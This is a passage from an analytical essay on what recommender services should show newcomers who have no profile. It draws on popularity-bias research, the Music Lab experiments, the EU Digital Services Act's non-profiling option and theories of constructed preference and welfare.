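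### Is this paternalism?

A listener might object that she came for music and didn't ask anyone to make her a better citizen. Choosing works because they are good for her, whether or not she would like them, looks paternalistic.

One reply is that every default selects something. Ferraro and colleagues call curation "a historical constant", because people have always found culture through someone's selection. A popularity list is also a selection, and one based on plays gives the most weight to heavy users' choices.

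This reply shows that a service that fills the page must choose what to put there, but it doesn't show that all reasons for choosing are equally acceptable. A popularity list is a rough guess at what the listener would pick. A public-service list may include something she will probably like less, because she or other people might benefit from it. If the benefit is supposed to be hers, the charge of paternalism fits, and the answer to it depends on what is good for someone without settled tastes. If the benefit is a more tolerant society, the service is asking her to contribute to a public good and should tell her so.

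Who chooses also matters, because a public broadcaster has a public mandate and can be held to account for its selection, while a private video platform has no such mandate and its editors answer to its owners. Either could answer much of the objection by labelling each work with the reason it is on the page and giving users a button to hide it.

### YouTube's empty homepage

A service can also decline to recommend anything. On 8 August 2023, YouTube announced that people who had turned their watch history off and had no significant prior history would get a homepage "with no feed of recommended videos" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube No Longer Suggests Videos on the Homepage*). Android Authority reported that the change would reach all users over the following months. According to YouTube's *View, delete or turn watch history on or off*, newcomers get the same page if they have declined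 recommendations based on their history. The technology site Chipp.in found that visitors who weren't signed in got no suggestions either, even after searching for and playing videos.

TechRadar's *Got a blank YouTube homepage?* reports that after the change, some people were delighted to be rid of unwanted videos, while others missed discovering things. Most of them were probably existing users who had turned their history off, so their reactions are weak evidence of how newcomers would react.

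An empty page works much better for newcomers who know what to search for. The jazz listener can type in her favourite musicians, but the student with the concert subscription has hardly anything to enter. She will rely on friends, teachers and advertisements instead, so they will have more influence on her taste and the service will have less.

YouTube's empty homepage is also a poor example of leaving users alone, because it pushes them toward personalised recommendations. In its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), the digital rights association EDRi told the Belgian regulator that turning watch history off takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. The homepage then permanently displays a prompt to turn it back on, which takes two clicks. EDRi argues that Google has a commercial reason for this design, since personalised recommendations keep people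 watching and so seeing advertisements. EDRi is a party to the dispute, but anyone can count the steps.

### What platforms show without profiling

EDRi's complaint relies partly on Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems, according to the text in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data, such as online behaviour, to infer things like a person's interests. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes the requirement as roughly a duty to offer a version that isn't personalised.

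Article 38 doesn't specify what this version should contain, so platforms have made different choices. TikTok lists its choices in *An update on fulfilling our commitments under the Digital Services Act* (2023). The digital rights group Xnet describes Instagram's option, and EDRi describes LinkedIn's and YouTube's.

| Part of the platform | What users get without profiling |
|---|---|
| TikTok's main feed | Popular videos from where they live and around the world |
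| TikTok's search | Popular content from their region, in their preferred language |
| TikTok's Following feed | Videos from creators they follow, in order of time |
| Instagram's feed | Posts from accounts they follow, in order of time |
| LinkedIn's feed | Most recent posts first |
| YouTube's homepage | No recommended videos |
| YouTube, beside a video | Recommendations, presumably without profiling |

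Popularity therefore determines what people see on TikTok's main feed, but not on Instagram's or LinkedIn's. A TikTok user with firm tastes who refuses profiling keeps her data out of the system, but she gets popular content by default because the system has no record of her tastes.

EDRi would like YouTube to offer something similar. It argues that an empty homepage breaches Article 38 because YouTube offers a homepage recommender that uses profiling but none that works without it. It suggests filling the page with a curated selection of popular videos, or with the most-watched videos of the past hour, day or week and a switch between them. It also praises PeerTube, an open-source video platform where viewers can sort videos by date, current popularity or likes. In the complaint, EDRi thus defends users' freedom of choice partly by asking for a default based on popularity.

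Auditors and courts have mostly considered whether people can find and use the option, so a platform could satisfy their demands and still show newcomers only popular content. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that the audit firm EY checked whether Facebook and Instagram users could easily reach the setting, in two nearly identical reports. At YouTube, EY also checked that changing the options affected the recommendations. In a case brought by the campaign group Bits of Freedom against Meta, an Amsterdam court found that the design of Facebook and Instagram seriously infringed users' autonomy. In March 2026 a German court ordered TikTok to change parts of its website's recommender because they weren't accessible and user-friendly enough, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *TikTok must change web-based recommender and reporting tools, German court rules*.

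### Can a default be neutral?

Roth (2019), in *Algorithmic Distortion of Informational Landscapes*, doubts that anyone can define neutrality without bringing in other values. To say that a system treats content equally, one has to say which kind of equality matters and why. Supporters of chronological order or an empty page face this problem if they argue that their options are neutral while editors and popularity lists take sides.

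If neutrality means giving every creator the same exposure, a chronological feed is not neutral, because it favours people who post often. Suppose a user follows twenty accounts, of which nineteen post once a day and one posts 21 times. That one account supplies more than half of her feed. A random list would favour the same account, because it gives every post an equal chance. Random lists also serve users badly, as Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii's test showed.

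Neutrality could also mean leaving people's choices as they would have been without the system. Roth compares algorithms with a similar baseline, in which people choose with as little algorithmic help as possible. An empty page comes closest to this, at least until the user types something. Roth cites studies in which suggestions shown during typing hardly changed what people searched for. But "related" searches can steer people from unusual requests toward common ones, and ranking web pages by the number of links to them sends more visitors to pages that are already prominent. TikTok's search without profiling shows popular content. YouTube says people can find trending videos, among other things, through the menu on its otherwise empty homepage. In these cases, the popularity default remains, one step after the opening page.

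Article 38 comes closest to a third idea of neutrality, that a system should ignore what it could infer about its user. A popularity list meets this standard, and so does an editor's page that is the same for everyone. But treating everyone the same can have very unequal results. In Haupt's example, giving everyone the majority item pleases nobody in the minority.

The better argument for time order is that users can understand it. Someone who follows twenty accounts knows why a post is at the top of her feed, and she can notice if a post is missing. But this helps only people who already follow someone. A newcomer who chooses Instagram's time-ordered feed finds it empty, so she has to look for accounts to follow, probably starting with names she already knows.

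## Does popularity show what a person would like?

The case for showing newcomers popular items assumes that other people's choices show what a newcomer would like. Suppose 80% of a music service's users have heard song A, and 40% of those listeners like it. Another 20% have heard song B, and 70% of those listeners like it. Of every 100 users, 32 like A and 14 like B, so a list ordered by likes puts A far ahead. But if the people who have heard each song are typical, a new listener has a 70% chance of liking B and a 40% chance of liking A.

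B's audience may not be typical, because people who know an obscure song have often gone looking for that kind of music. If A's audience is typical, B is still the better guess as long as at least about a third of the people who haven't heard B would like it. Otherwise A is. So whether popularity is a good guide depends on how people came across the items and who those people were.

### Discovering, liking and rating

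Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, work out when a count of likes leads to good recommendations. Before a like appears in a service's records, somebody has to discover the item, like it and decide to rate it. The share of all users who have rated an item positively is therefore

P(like it) × P(have discovered it, if they like it) × P(rate it, if they have discovered it and like it)

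A service that knows nothing about a user should rank items by P(like it) alone. A popularity list ranks them by the product of all three factors, so the other two can change the order.

Cañamares and Castells compare ranking items by popularity, meaning the number of positive ratings, with ranking them by average rating, which they simplify to the share of an item's ratings that are positive. Both methods give everyone the same list. If the chance that someone discovers and rates an item depends only on whether they like it, both methods produce the best possible shared list.

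A song that more people would like gets more positive ratings and a higher average rating, whether people mostly rate what they like or what they dislike. Suppose people rate half the songs they like and a tenth of those they don't. Per hundred users, a song that 60% would like then gets 30 positive ratings and 4 negative ones, while a song that 30% would like gets 15 and 7. If people instead rate a tenth of the songs they like and half of those they don't, the first song gets 6 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, while the second gets 3 and 35.

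When people are as likely to rate an item they dislike as one they like, the average rating gives the best list, and popularity usually doesn't. This can happen, for example, when advertising determines what people hear and they rate all of it. A popularity list is still nearly as good as the best one if items differ much more in appeal than in exposure, but it is close to a random list if they differ much more in exposure.

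In most real markets, whether people discover an item depends partly on whether they would like it and partly on promotion and luck. Cañamares and Castells show that any result is then possible, including a popularity list that does worse than a random one. They also drew 10,000 random sets of discovery and liking probabilities for a catalogue of 3,700 items. On average, ranking by popularity did only slightly better than random, and ranking by average rating did better than popularity. Real markets are not random draws, so these averages are a neutral starting point and don't predict how popularity would perform in a real market.

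Recommending popular items can do worse than recommending at random if people spread the word about things they dislike. *Exploring social network effects on popularity biases in recommender systems*, an earlier study by Cañamares and Castells, simulated 4,039 people telling their friends about items on a real network of Facebook friendships. When people mostly talked about items they liked, popular items were good recommendations. When they talked only about items they disliked, the best-known items were ones that few people liked, and popularity did worse than random even when it counted only positive ratings. When people passed on everything they came across, popularity worked on the Facebook network but was close to random on an artificial network where news travelled faster.

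### A test with randomly assigned songs

To test their theory on real tastes, Cañamares and Castells drew about 1,000 tracks at random from Deezer's catalogue and recruited about 1,000 listeners through a crowdsourcing site. Each person heard about 100 of the tracks, and each track got about 100 listeners. Listeners said whether they liked each track and whether they had heard it before. Because the tracks were assigned at random and everyone had to answer, neither promotion nor self-selection could affect the roughly 100,000 answers.

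The researchers could then simulate an ordinary service by giving the ranking methods only the answers about tracks listeners already knew, and use the remaining answers to check whether the recommendations were good. They also made two artificial versions of the data by changing which tracks were marked as known to each listener.

| Answers that the ranking used | Popularity | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
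| All tracks, randomly assigned | Clearly better than random | About the same as popularity |
| Only tracks that listeners already knew | Slightly worse than random | Better than popularity |
| Known tracks, with knowledge made unrelated to liking | Better than random | Better than popularity |
| Known tracks, with knowledge made to depend only on liking | Better than random | Slightly worse than popularity |

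In the second row, which is closest to real life, the top track on the popularity list pleased listeners slightly less often than a random track. The difference was statistically significant. The average rating did not do very well either.

This striking result may not carry over to newcomers. As is usual in such tests, the system never recommended a track that the listener had already rated in its data. Suppose 80 people in a hundred know a hit and 60 of them like it, while only 5 of the other 20 would like it. The hit pleases 65% of all the people, but only 25% of those who haven't heard it. A service doesn't know what a new user has heard elsewhere, so it may well recommend a hit that she already loves. The test therefore shows more about introducing people to unfamiliar music than about pleasing them on their first day. Its thousand tracks were also drawn at random from a huge catalogue,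 so they probably included few real hits.

### Why ordinary tests flatter popularity

Researchers usually test recommenders on old data. They hide some of each person's ratings and count a recommendation as a success only if the item has a hidden positive rating from that person. For the two songs, with every rating hidden, the success rate is 32% for A and 14% for B, because only those shares of users have heard and liked them. A scores higher even if B would please 70% of the people who played it. A recommender can therefore score well by guessing what people have already come across.

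In the Deezer data, the error was large enough to reverse the comparison between popular and random recommendations. When Cañamares and Castells scored the recommendations in the usual way, counting only tracks that listeners already knew, popularity came out far ahead of random. When they used all the answers, it did slightly worse than random. The error also affects personalised systems. Of two versions of an algorithm that recommends what similar users liked, the one that leaned toward popular tracks did better under the usual scoring, but the one that leaned toward highly rated tracks did better when all the answers counted.

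This weakens the best evidence for the popularity default, including the test by Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii. Their list of the most-rated films included films that people had watched and enjoyed, but such a test can't show that another list would have pleased fewer people.

Data from a live service have a similar flaw. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that a recommender's earlier estimate of an item's appeal affects whether the item is shown, where on the page, and to whom. The click rate therefore reflects both the item's appeal and the exposure it got. Dividing clicks by showings corrects for how many people saw the item, but not for who they were.

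### The Music Lab

Even if everyone has the same chance to discover a song, people may choose it because others did. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured this with a website called the Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, could play 48 songs by unknown bands. They rated a song from one to five stars while it played and could then download it.

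The site randomly put a fifth of the participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so together they in effect ran a real market's history eight times. There were two such experiments, each with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement, while in the second, the worlds listed them in order of downloads.

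Download counts strongly affected which songs people played. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that when songs were arranged randomly, participants who saw the counts had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song at the time and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. When songs were listed in order of downloads, the chances were almost 50% for the top song and about 5% for one in the middle.

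As a result, different songs became the most popular in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues used a song's share of downloads in the independent group as a measure of its quality. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A song's share of downloads differed between worlds by about 50% more when the list was ordered by downloads than when it was arranged randomly, although chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time.

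Averaged over all eight worlds, a song's success followed its appeal closely. But a real service has only one world, so it can't average out the luck in its charts. Market share varied most from world to world for the songs with the most appeal. A popularity list is therefore better at excluding bad songs than at picking the best one, which still makes it somewhat useful to a newcomer.

The counts seem to have affected which songs people tried much more than how they reacted to them. If so, downloads per play would have been a better guide to a song's appeal than total downloads. In the experiment with the ordered list, people who saw counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played and rated songs 3.3 stars on average, compared with 38% and 3.2 stars for the independent group. But in a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older participants, people who saw counts downloaded 19% of the songs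 they played, compared with 14% for the independent group, so the counts may have made people like songs more or led them to better ones.

Those older participants also played about twice as many songs each, and their worlds differed less. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because every song got a reasonable number of plays, so people noticed the good ones. In the first two experiments, the typical participant played only one song. Popularity should be better evidence where people try many things before they choose.

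The third experiment also shows how much popularity depends on whose choices a service counts. The correlation between the songs' appeal to the independent groups in the second and third experiments was only 0.37, although neither group saw any counts. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, ranked in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment, whose participants were mostly teenagers and young adults. Among the third experiment's older participants, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. A sixty-year-old who joins a service used mostly by teenagers gets poor guidance from its charts, even if every teenager chose independently.

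Salganik and colleagues expect imitation to be stronger in real markets than in the Music Lab, since real markets have advertising, critics and far more songs. But people there also spend money and come back, which may give them more reason to notice that a hit is dull.

### How a large count can hold little information

Suppose two albums come out, and one is better. Each buyer has a private hint, such as an overheard remark, that points to the better album 70% of the time. People buy one after another, and each can see what earlier buyers chose but not their hints. The first buyer follows her hint. The second also follows his, assuming people trust their own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced.

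If the first two buyers both bought album A, the third should choose A even if her own hint favours B, because two hints outweigh one. Her purchase therefore gives later buyers no information about her hint, and every later buyer is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

If the first two buyers disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again. Eventually one album leads by two sales, and every later buyer chooses it too. The worse album gets this lead about 16% of the time (0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²)). A thousand sales may then hold no more information than two hints. If the buyers hadn't seen one another's choices, about 700 in a thousand would have chosen the better album, and the sales figures would almost certainly show which one it was.

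Salganik and colleagues say their results resemble information cascades but are not identical to them. Music Lab participants could play a song before downloading it, so they kept adding information of their own. Salganik and Watts still describe a paradox in which seeing what is popular gives people useful information, but their use of it makes later counts less informative. A service makes its own data less informative in the same way when it shows every newcomer its most-played songs and then counts the newcomers' plays.

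Popularity can also correct itself. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option could rise from a small minority to the lead if enough people resist the crowd and choose what is best, which gives others a reason to do the same. *Leading the Herd astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order. Correction seems to happen, but newcomers who arrive before it is complete are still pointed to the wrong songs.

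### How people use popularity when they choose

An item can be popular because it is good or because it suits many people. Tucker and Zhang (2011), in *How Does Popularity Information Affect Choices?*, give the example of a business student who sees 90 people enrolled in "Strategy" and 89 in "Applied Stochastic Discrete Choice Models". Far fewer students want to study discrete choice models, so the student can infer from the nearly equal enrollment that the discrete choice course is probably better.

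A field experiment tested whether people reason this way on a website listing New England wedding businesses. For two months in 2006, the site ranked its 69 bridal shops by past clicks and displayed the click counts. It listed 51 florists alphabetically without counts, and it ranked 47 caterers by clicks but hid the counts. Bridal shops whose past clicks were one standard deviation above average gained about 31 extra clicks compared with florists. They gained about 15 compared with caterers, though this figure is less certain. This suggests that around half of the effect came from a higher position on the page.

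Popular shops in towns of fewer than 50,000 people gained about 44 more clicks than equally popular shops in larger towns, as Tucker and Zhang had predicted. But only one category displayed the numbers, so something particular to bridal shops might have contributed. Clicks also don't show whether the brides were happy with the shops.

A service can't simply apply this reasoning to newcomers. A bride knows whether a small-town shop is convenient for her, so she can learn about its quality from its popularity. A service that knows nothing about a user can't tell whether an item with narrow appeal would suit them, so broad appeal is a real advantage. If the service corrected its popularity charts for breadth of appeal, it would recommend the best course on discrete choice models to people who mostly want to study strategy.

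When people can see both an average score and the number of reviews, most rely more on the score. In *Ranking with Social Cues*, Analytis, Delfino and colleagues (2017) asked 60 people to choose between pairs of books and another 60 to choose between pairs of films. Each person made 200 choices, seeing only each item's average score and number of reviews, taken from Amazon or IMDb. At the end, each person received one of the items they had chosen. In nine out of ten pairs, one item had the higher score and the other had more reviews.

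| Information used to predict a choice | Books | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews only | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Average score only | 65.5% | 71.7% |
| Both, with each doubling of reviews counting equally | 73.6% | 79.2% |

For books, the number of reviews alone predicted choices little better than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time, but it helped when combined with the score. Most participants accepted a somewhat lower score for an item with more reviews. A few in each experiment gave more weight to the number of reviews, so even this impersonal information doesn't lead everyone to the same choice. The experiments measured what people chose, not how much they enjoyed it, so they can't show whether people were right to give popularity any weight.

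People may give popularity too much weight. *The love of large numbers* (2017) reports that people sometimes preferred the product with more reviews even when a statistical model indicated that it was probably worse. This can happen when scores are low. If two products both average two stars, the one with 500 reviews is almost certainly bad, while the one with five may have had unlucky reviews. According to Stanford News (2017), the researchers also examined 15 million Amazon reviews of more than 350,000 products and found no relationship between a product's number of reviews and its rating, so shoppers could not judge the rating from the number of reviews alone. One of the researchers, Powell, cautioned that better products may still become more popular.

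### When to trust popularity, and what to use instead

Popularity helped people choose well in at least one setting. *Observational Learning* describes a field experiment in which some restaurant customers saw a list of the five most popular dishes. Demand for those dishes rose by about 13 to 18%, and the customers reported a better dining experience. Merely naming some sample dishes had neither effect. There was also modest evidence that infrequent customers, the closest to newcomers, responded more strongly.

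Popularity is a good guide to what a restaurant customer would like. Everyone reads the same menu, so customers are roughly equally likely to notice each dish. Before the experiment, they presumably ordered without seeing a ranking, so most of their choices were independent. They also had much in common with the next customer, because they had all picked the same restaurant. On an online service, popularity is good evidence of what a new user would like to the extent that similar conditions hold, and if the service counts something that reflects enjoyment, such as finished films, rather than just clicks. A small catalogue of documentaries might meet these conditions, but a video platform that has promoted its own hits for years probably doesn't.

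Where items have had very unequal exposure, the average rating is a better default than the number of likes, but it needs an adjustment. A song with three ratings, all positive, has a perfect average, and a list of such songs would be mostly luck. Cañamares and Castells therefore use a smoothed average, which adds a fixed number of imaginary ratings at the typical level to every item. This is the same shrinkage that a Bayesian recommender applies to uncertain estimates. Suppose the typical song pleases 40% of its listeners, and the service adds 20 imaginary ratings, 8 of them positive:

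| Song | Ratings | Positive ratings | Average | Smoothed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 32 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 20 | 14 | 70% | 55% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 100% | 48% |

A ranks first by number of likes, C by plain average, and B by smoothed average. Under the smoothed average, C stays ahead of A until more people have rated it. Smoothing requires choosing how many imaginary ratings to add, but Cañamares and Castells found that the simple rule of adding the average number of ratings per item worked quite well.

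Smoothing can't correct for an unusual audience. Suppose 500 people have rated an opera recording and 90% of them like it, because only opera lovers played it. Its smoothed average is 88%, so the service would recommend opera to everyone. A popularity list avoids this mistake, because 450 likes are few on a large service. This is the best reason to give popularity some weight when audiences choose for themselves. It may also be part of why people in the experiment by Analytis and colleagues preferred items with more reviews.

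The people who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. *Who Owns the Data?* (2021), a review of research on online data, describes a model in which ratings are distorted because people buy what they already expect to like and because those with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) found that reviews written on the web had substantially lower ratings than reviews collected by email, and that the email reviews were more stable over time. Asking more people for reviews helps only partly. According to *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), prompts reduce random error but also push scores toward the maximum, and the additional reviews may be less sensitive to changes in product quality.

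The most reliable non-personalized default is an item's popularity when users are shown items at random. The service shows each item to a random sample of users and counts how many like it. Every item then gets equal exposure to a similar audience, so ranking by number of likes and ranking by average rating produce nearly the same list, as they did when Cañamares and Castells assigned tracks at random. Some services already have such data. For example, the KuaiRand dataset, which *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* uses, includes videos that a platform inserted into users' feeds at random.

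Random exposure takes the place of some good recommendations, and it replaces more of them when the service tests more items. With 100 listeners per song, the share who like it is usually accurate to within ten percentage points. Testing a million songs this way would take 100 million plays, mostly of songs the listener doesn't care for. Testing 500 candidates would take 50,000 plays, which a large service could spread thinly across its users. The smoothed average could supply most of the candidates, and editors could add new or neglected ones.

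The sample should be newcomers where possible, because different age groups in the Music Lab liked different songs. The service should also hide play counts during the test so that people don't copy one another. The resulting list would give the jazz listener and the student a fairer estimate of what most newcomers enjoy, but users with minority tastes would still get the majority's favourites.

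## What is good for a person without settled tastes

Suppose a service has shown songs to newcomers at random and now knows what share of them likes each song. It can use these figures to predict how the student with the concert subscription will react to a piece, but she has no settled taste. If what is good for people is getting what they prefer, the service has no preference of hers to satisfy.

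### Preference, choice and welfare

Recommenders are usually said to estimate what users prefer and then recommend items that are good for them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) point out that this account is a moral justification as well as a technical description. The justification is consequentialist, meaning that recommenders are judged by their results, and a result is good for someone to the extent that it satisfies her preferences.

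Khosrowi and Beck call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, so most of it lacks a theory of which preferences matter for welfare. In their view, it relies instead on economic ideas that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They question whether recommenders have any genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences, and they outline an interdisciplinary research programme to develop the missing theory.

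What people play is an imperfect guide to their welfare. When the father falls asleep with a video running, the service records a choice that reflects no preference. Someone who stays up until two in the morning for one more episode and regrets it at seven got what she preferred but is worse off. For users with settled tastes, such failures may be rare enough that plays are still a useful guide to welfare. The student's plays can't be a guide in this way, because the student has no settled preference for them to express.

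Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, had already traced the field's methods to neoclassical welfare economics. They write that the traditional task of "finding good items" neglects where preferences come from and how easily they change, and that it is close to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers people's preferences from their choices. They propose counting the interests of creators, platforms and society as well as those of users. This reveals conflicts between these groups, but a service still needs to know what is good for the user before it can weigh her interests against anyone else's.

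A similar complaint comes from research on travel. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that two people who visit the same places may differ in how much a long journey bothers them, so "behavioral similarity is not welfare similarity".

A service that aims only to satisfy its users still relies on a standard of welfare, namely satisfaction. This standard differs from getting what one prefers, and it can be a good one for someone without preferences if there is a reason to adopt it.

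### Preferences that people construct

Many psychologists doubt that people have a ready-made ranking of options even in simple matters. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the evidence, including an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered pairs of bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
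| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

The gamblers chose each bet about equally often. Then they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, and about 88% put a higher price on the riskier bet. Among those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher. Someone who acts on both answers can lose money without gambling. If he prefers the safer bet but values it at eight chips and the riskier one at ten, he will buy the riskier bet for ten, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for eight.

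The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave differently around psychologists, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in markets where people repeated their decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

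Slovic thinks the reversals happen because naming a price makes people think about the money they could win, while choosing makes them think about the odds. When the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

A recommender also measures people's preferences by counting plays, collecting star ratings and asking newcomers to pick favourites, and each method might rank the same songs differently. In their book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people as building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. A song's play count and its place at the top of the page are such cues.

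Still, songs differ from bets because people have feelings about a song while it plays, whereas nobody has a feeling about two chances in twelve of winning 79 chips. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on the claim that a newcomer has a hidden ranking of songs than on the claim that she enjoys the one she is hearing. *Values and preferences* also points out that the word "constructed" is ambiguous. If it means only that preferences vary with context, then nearly all preferences are constructed, including those of a jazz listener who wants ballads at night and bebop in the morning. A recommender system can learn that pattern, but if "constructed" means that a listener had no preference until she was asked, the system had no earlier preference to discover.

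Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. They argue that people construct preferences when they first enter a field and develop stable ones with experience. To observe this from the beginning, they had 84 students earn points by listening to unpleasant noises, for which nobody already had a taste. The noises varied in loudness and length. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third chose between pairs in which one noise was plainly the worse deal, and a fourth faced real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more points. The fourth group's preferences stabilised fastest. Further studies found that making choices, and repeating them, also increased stability.

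Choosing between pairs of clips may therefore help create the taste it seems to reveal, and hard comparisons may create it faster. But a stable preference isn't necessarily good for the listener, who could settle just as firmly on something she would have abandoned after hearing more.

### A teenager's first page

Imagine a fourteen-year-old boy who opens a music service for the first time. He has heard music at home and in shops but has never chosen any. The service could show him a page of current hits, or a mixed page of folk, jazz, hip-hop and film music that most of his classmates don't know. Suppose he would be content after a year with either page, but the hits page would make him a pop fan and the mixed page would give him broader and less common tastes.

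If the boy's present enjoyment is what matters, the service should play whatever he will probably enjoy most. He doesn't need settled preferences for this, because he can enjoy a song without having wanted it beforehand. This approach favours popular songs, as long as the service counts how many newcomers enjoy a song and not just how many play it. When a suggestion might leave someone worse off, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* recommends holding back or choosing an option with less risk of a bad experience. This caution makes sense for trips, which use up time and money even if the destination disappoints. A bad song wastes only a few seconds, so the service can take more risks when choosing songs for the boy.

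The length of time that counts as the present also matters. Suppose he would rate a hit 6 out of 10 at every hearing, while a piece in an unfamiliar style would get 3 the first time and one point more each time until it reached 8. The hit would give him more total enjoyment over seven hearings, but the unfamiliar piece would give him more over eight or more. A service that relied on first reactions would never detect this. And if both pages would bring him equal enjoyment over the year, this standard gives no reason to prefer either.

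### Being glad afterwards

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a different test for nudges, which are ways of presenting options that influence people but leave them free to choose. A nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) admits that this test is hard to apply to people who had no prior preference. His example is Mary, whom a default rule enrols in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She prefers that plan, but if the default had been an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have preferred that one instead.

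Like Mary, the boy will approve of whichever page he gets, hits or mixed. Sunstein's test therefore permits both, and it favours popular items only over pages that the boy would dislike even in retrospect. Sunstein considers the test a real constraint because it would reject putting salad at the front of a cafeteria if customers ended up disliking the salad. To choose among the defaults that pass, he suggests examining people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people actively choose. For music, the second suggestion amounts to a popularity list that counts only deliberate choices by people who know the alternatives.

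Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, objects that even the later approval may not be stable. Sunstein describes a patient, Thomas, who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines that, shortly before the operation, Thomas reads a medical website that stresses the risks, and he wishes he had refused. His judgement of what makes him better off depends on the context, so it can't determine which context he should choose in.

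The same could happen to the boy. He may be happy with his hits while he uses the app, but feel that the service has kept something from him after a cousin spends an evening playing him twenty records he has never heard of. The service would record only his satisfaction in the app. Sugden's objection is convincing when a person's judgements conflict in this way. If he approves of his start in every setting he encounters, Sunstein's test is informative, though it still can't rank two starts that would both pass.

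The boy could also have a wish about his taste before he has the taste. He might want to know a lot about music, or to be able to talk to his classmates about it, and the service could aim to fulfil either wish. Sugden suggests a way to find out how common such wishes are. When Sunstein asked about 200 people whether they had any problem with self-control, 70% said yes, but Sugden considered the question too easy to agree with. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves, such as a button that locks gamblers out of their accounts. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used such a button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. A music service could offer newcomers an "unfamiliar music" setting and see who turns it on and leaves it on.

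### What he would want if he knew more

Perhaps the service should aim at what the boy would prefer if he had full information and made no mistakes. This standard is clear in some cases. If he skips everything labelled "jazz" because he thinks the word means lift music, his uninformed choice shouldn't count for much. If a song is popular mainly because it started at the top of a chart, as happened in the Music Lab, informed listeners might not choose it.

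But the standard assumes that there is an informed preference to find. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* argues that using "purified" preferences as the standard is inconsistent with the finding that people construct their preferences when they choose. In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a discussion of Sugden's book, Collins retells a case in which Joe goes to a café and wants whatever is at the front of the display, cake or fruit. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has a perfect memory, a brilliant mind and complete self-control. He also wants whatever is at the front. Joe isn't making a reasoning mistake, so correcting mistakes wouldn't reveal whether he "really" prefers cake or fruit.

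To be fully informed about a song, the boy has to hear it, and hearing it may change what he likes. If he heard the whole catalogue starting with the hits, he might end up with different preferences than if he had started with the folk songs, though he would be equally well informed either way. This standard therefore favours popular items only where well-informed listeners like them whatever they heard first. In other cases, it doesn't settle which music he should start with.

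### Keeping later choices open

If a service can't predict what music the boy will want, it could try to widen the range he is able to enjoy. By this standard, a first page is good if he can find and enjoy more kinds of music afterward.

This standard leaves room for popular songs. A well-known song can be an easy way into a style, and the Deezer listeners who took up a new style began with its more popular tracks. A page of popular songs does well by this standard if they come from many styles, and less well if they are all of one kind. Songs that the boy will hear anyway in shops and at parties also count for less.

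But the standard can't be the only one, because having a taste closes some options. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of a first-time parent who looks at every pushchair in the shop, while an experienced one considers only the light ones. The experienced parent considers fewer options and is better off. If the boy comes to love string quartets, he will spend less time on everything else, and it would be unreasonable to count that as a loss just because he was more open before. The standard also doesn't specify how to count options. Ten styles of electronic dance music might be ten options or one, so a service could justify very different pages by counting differently.

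### Making up his own mind

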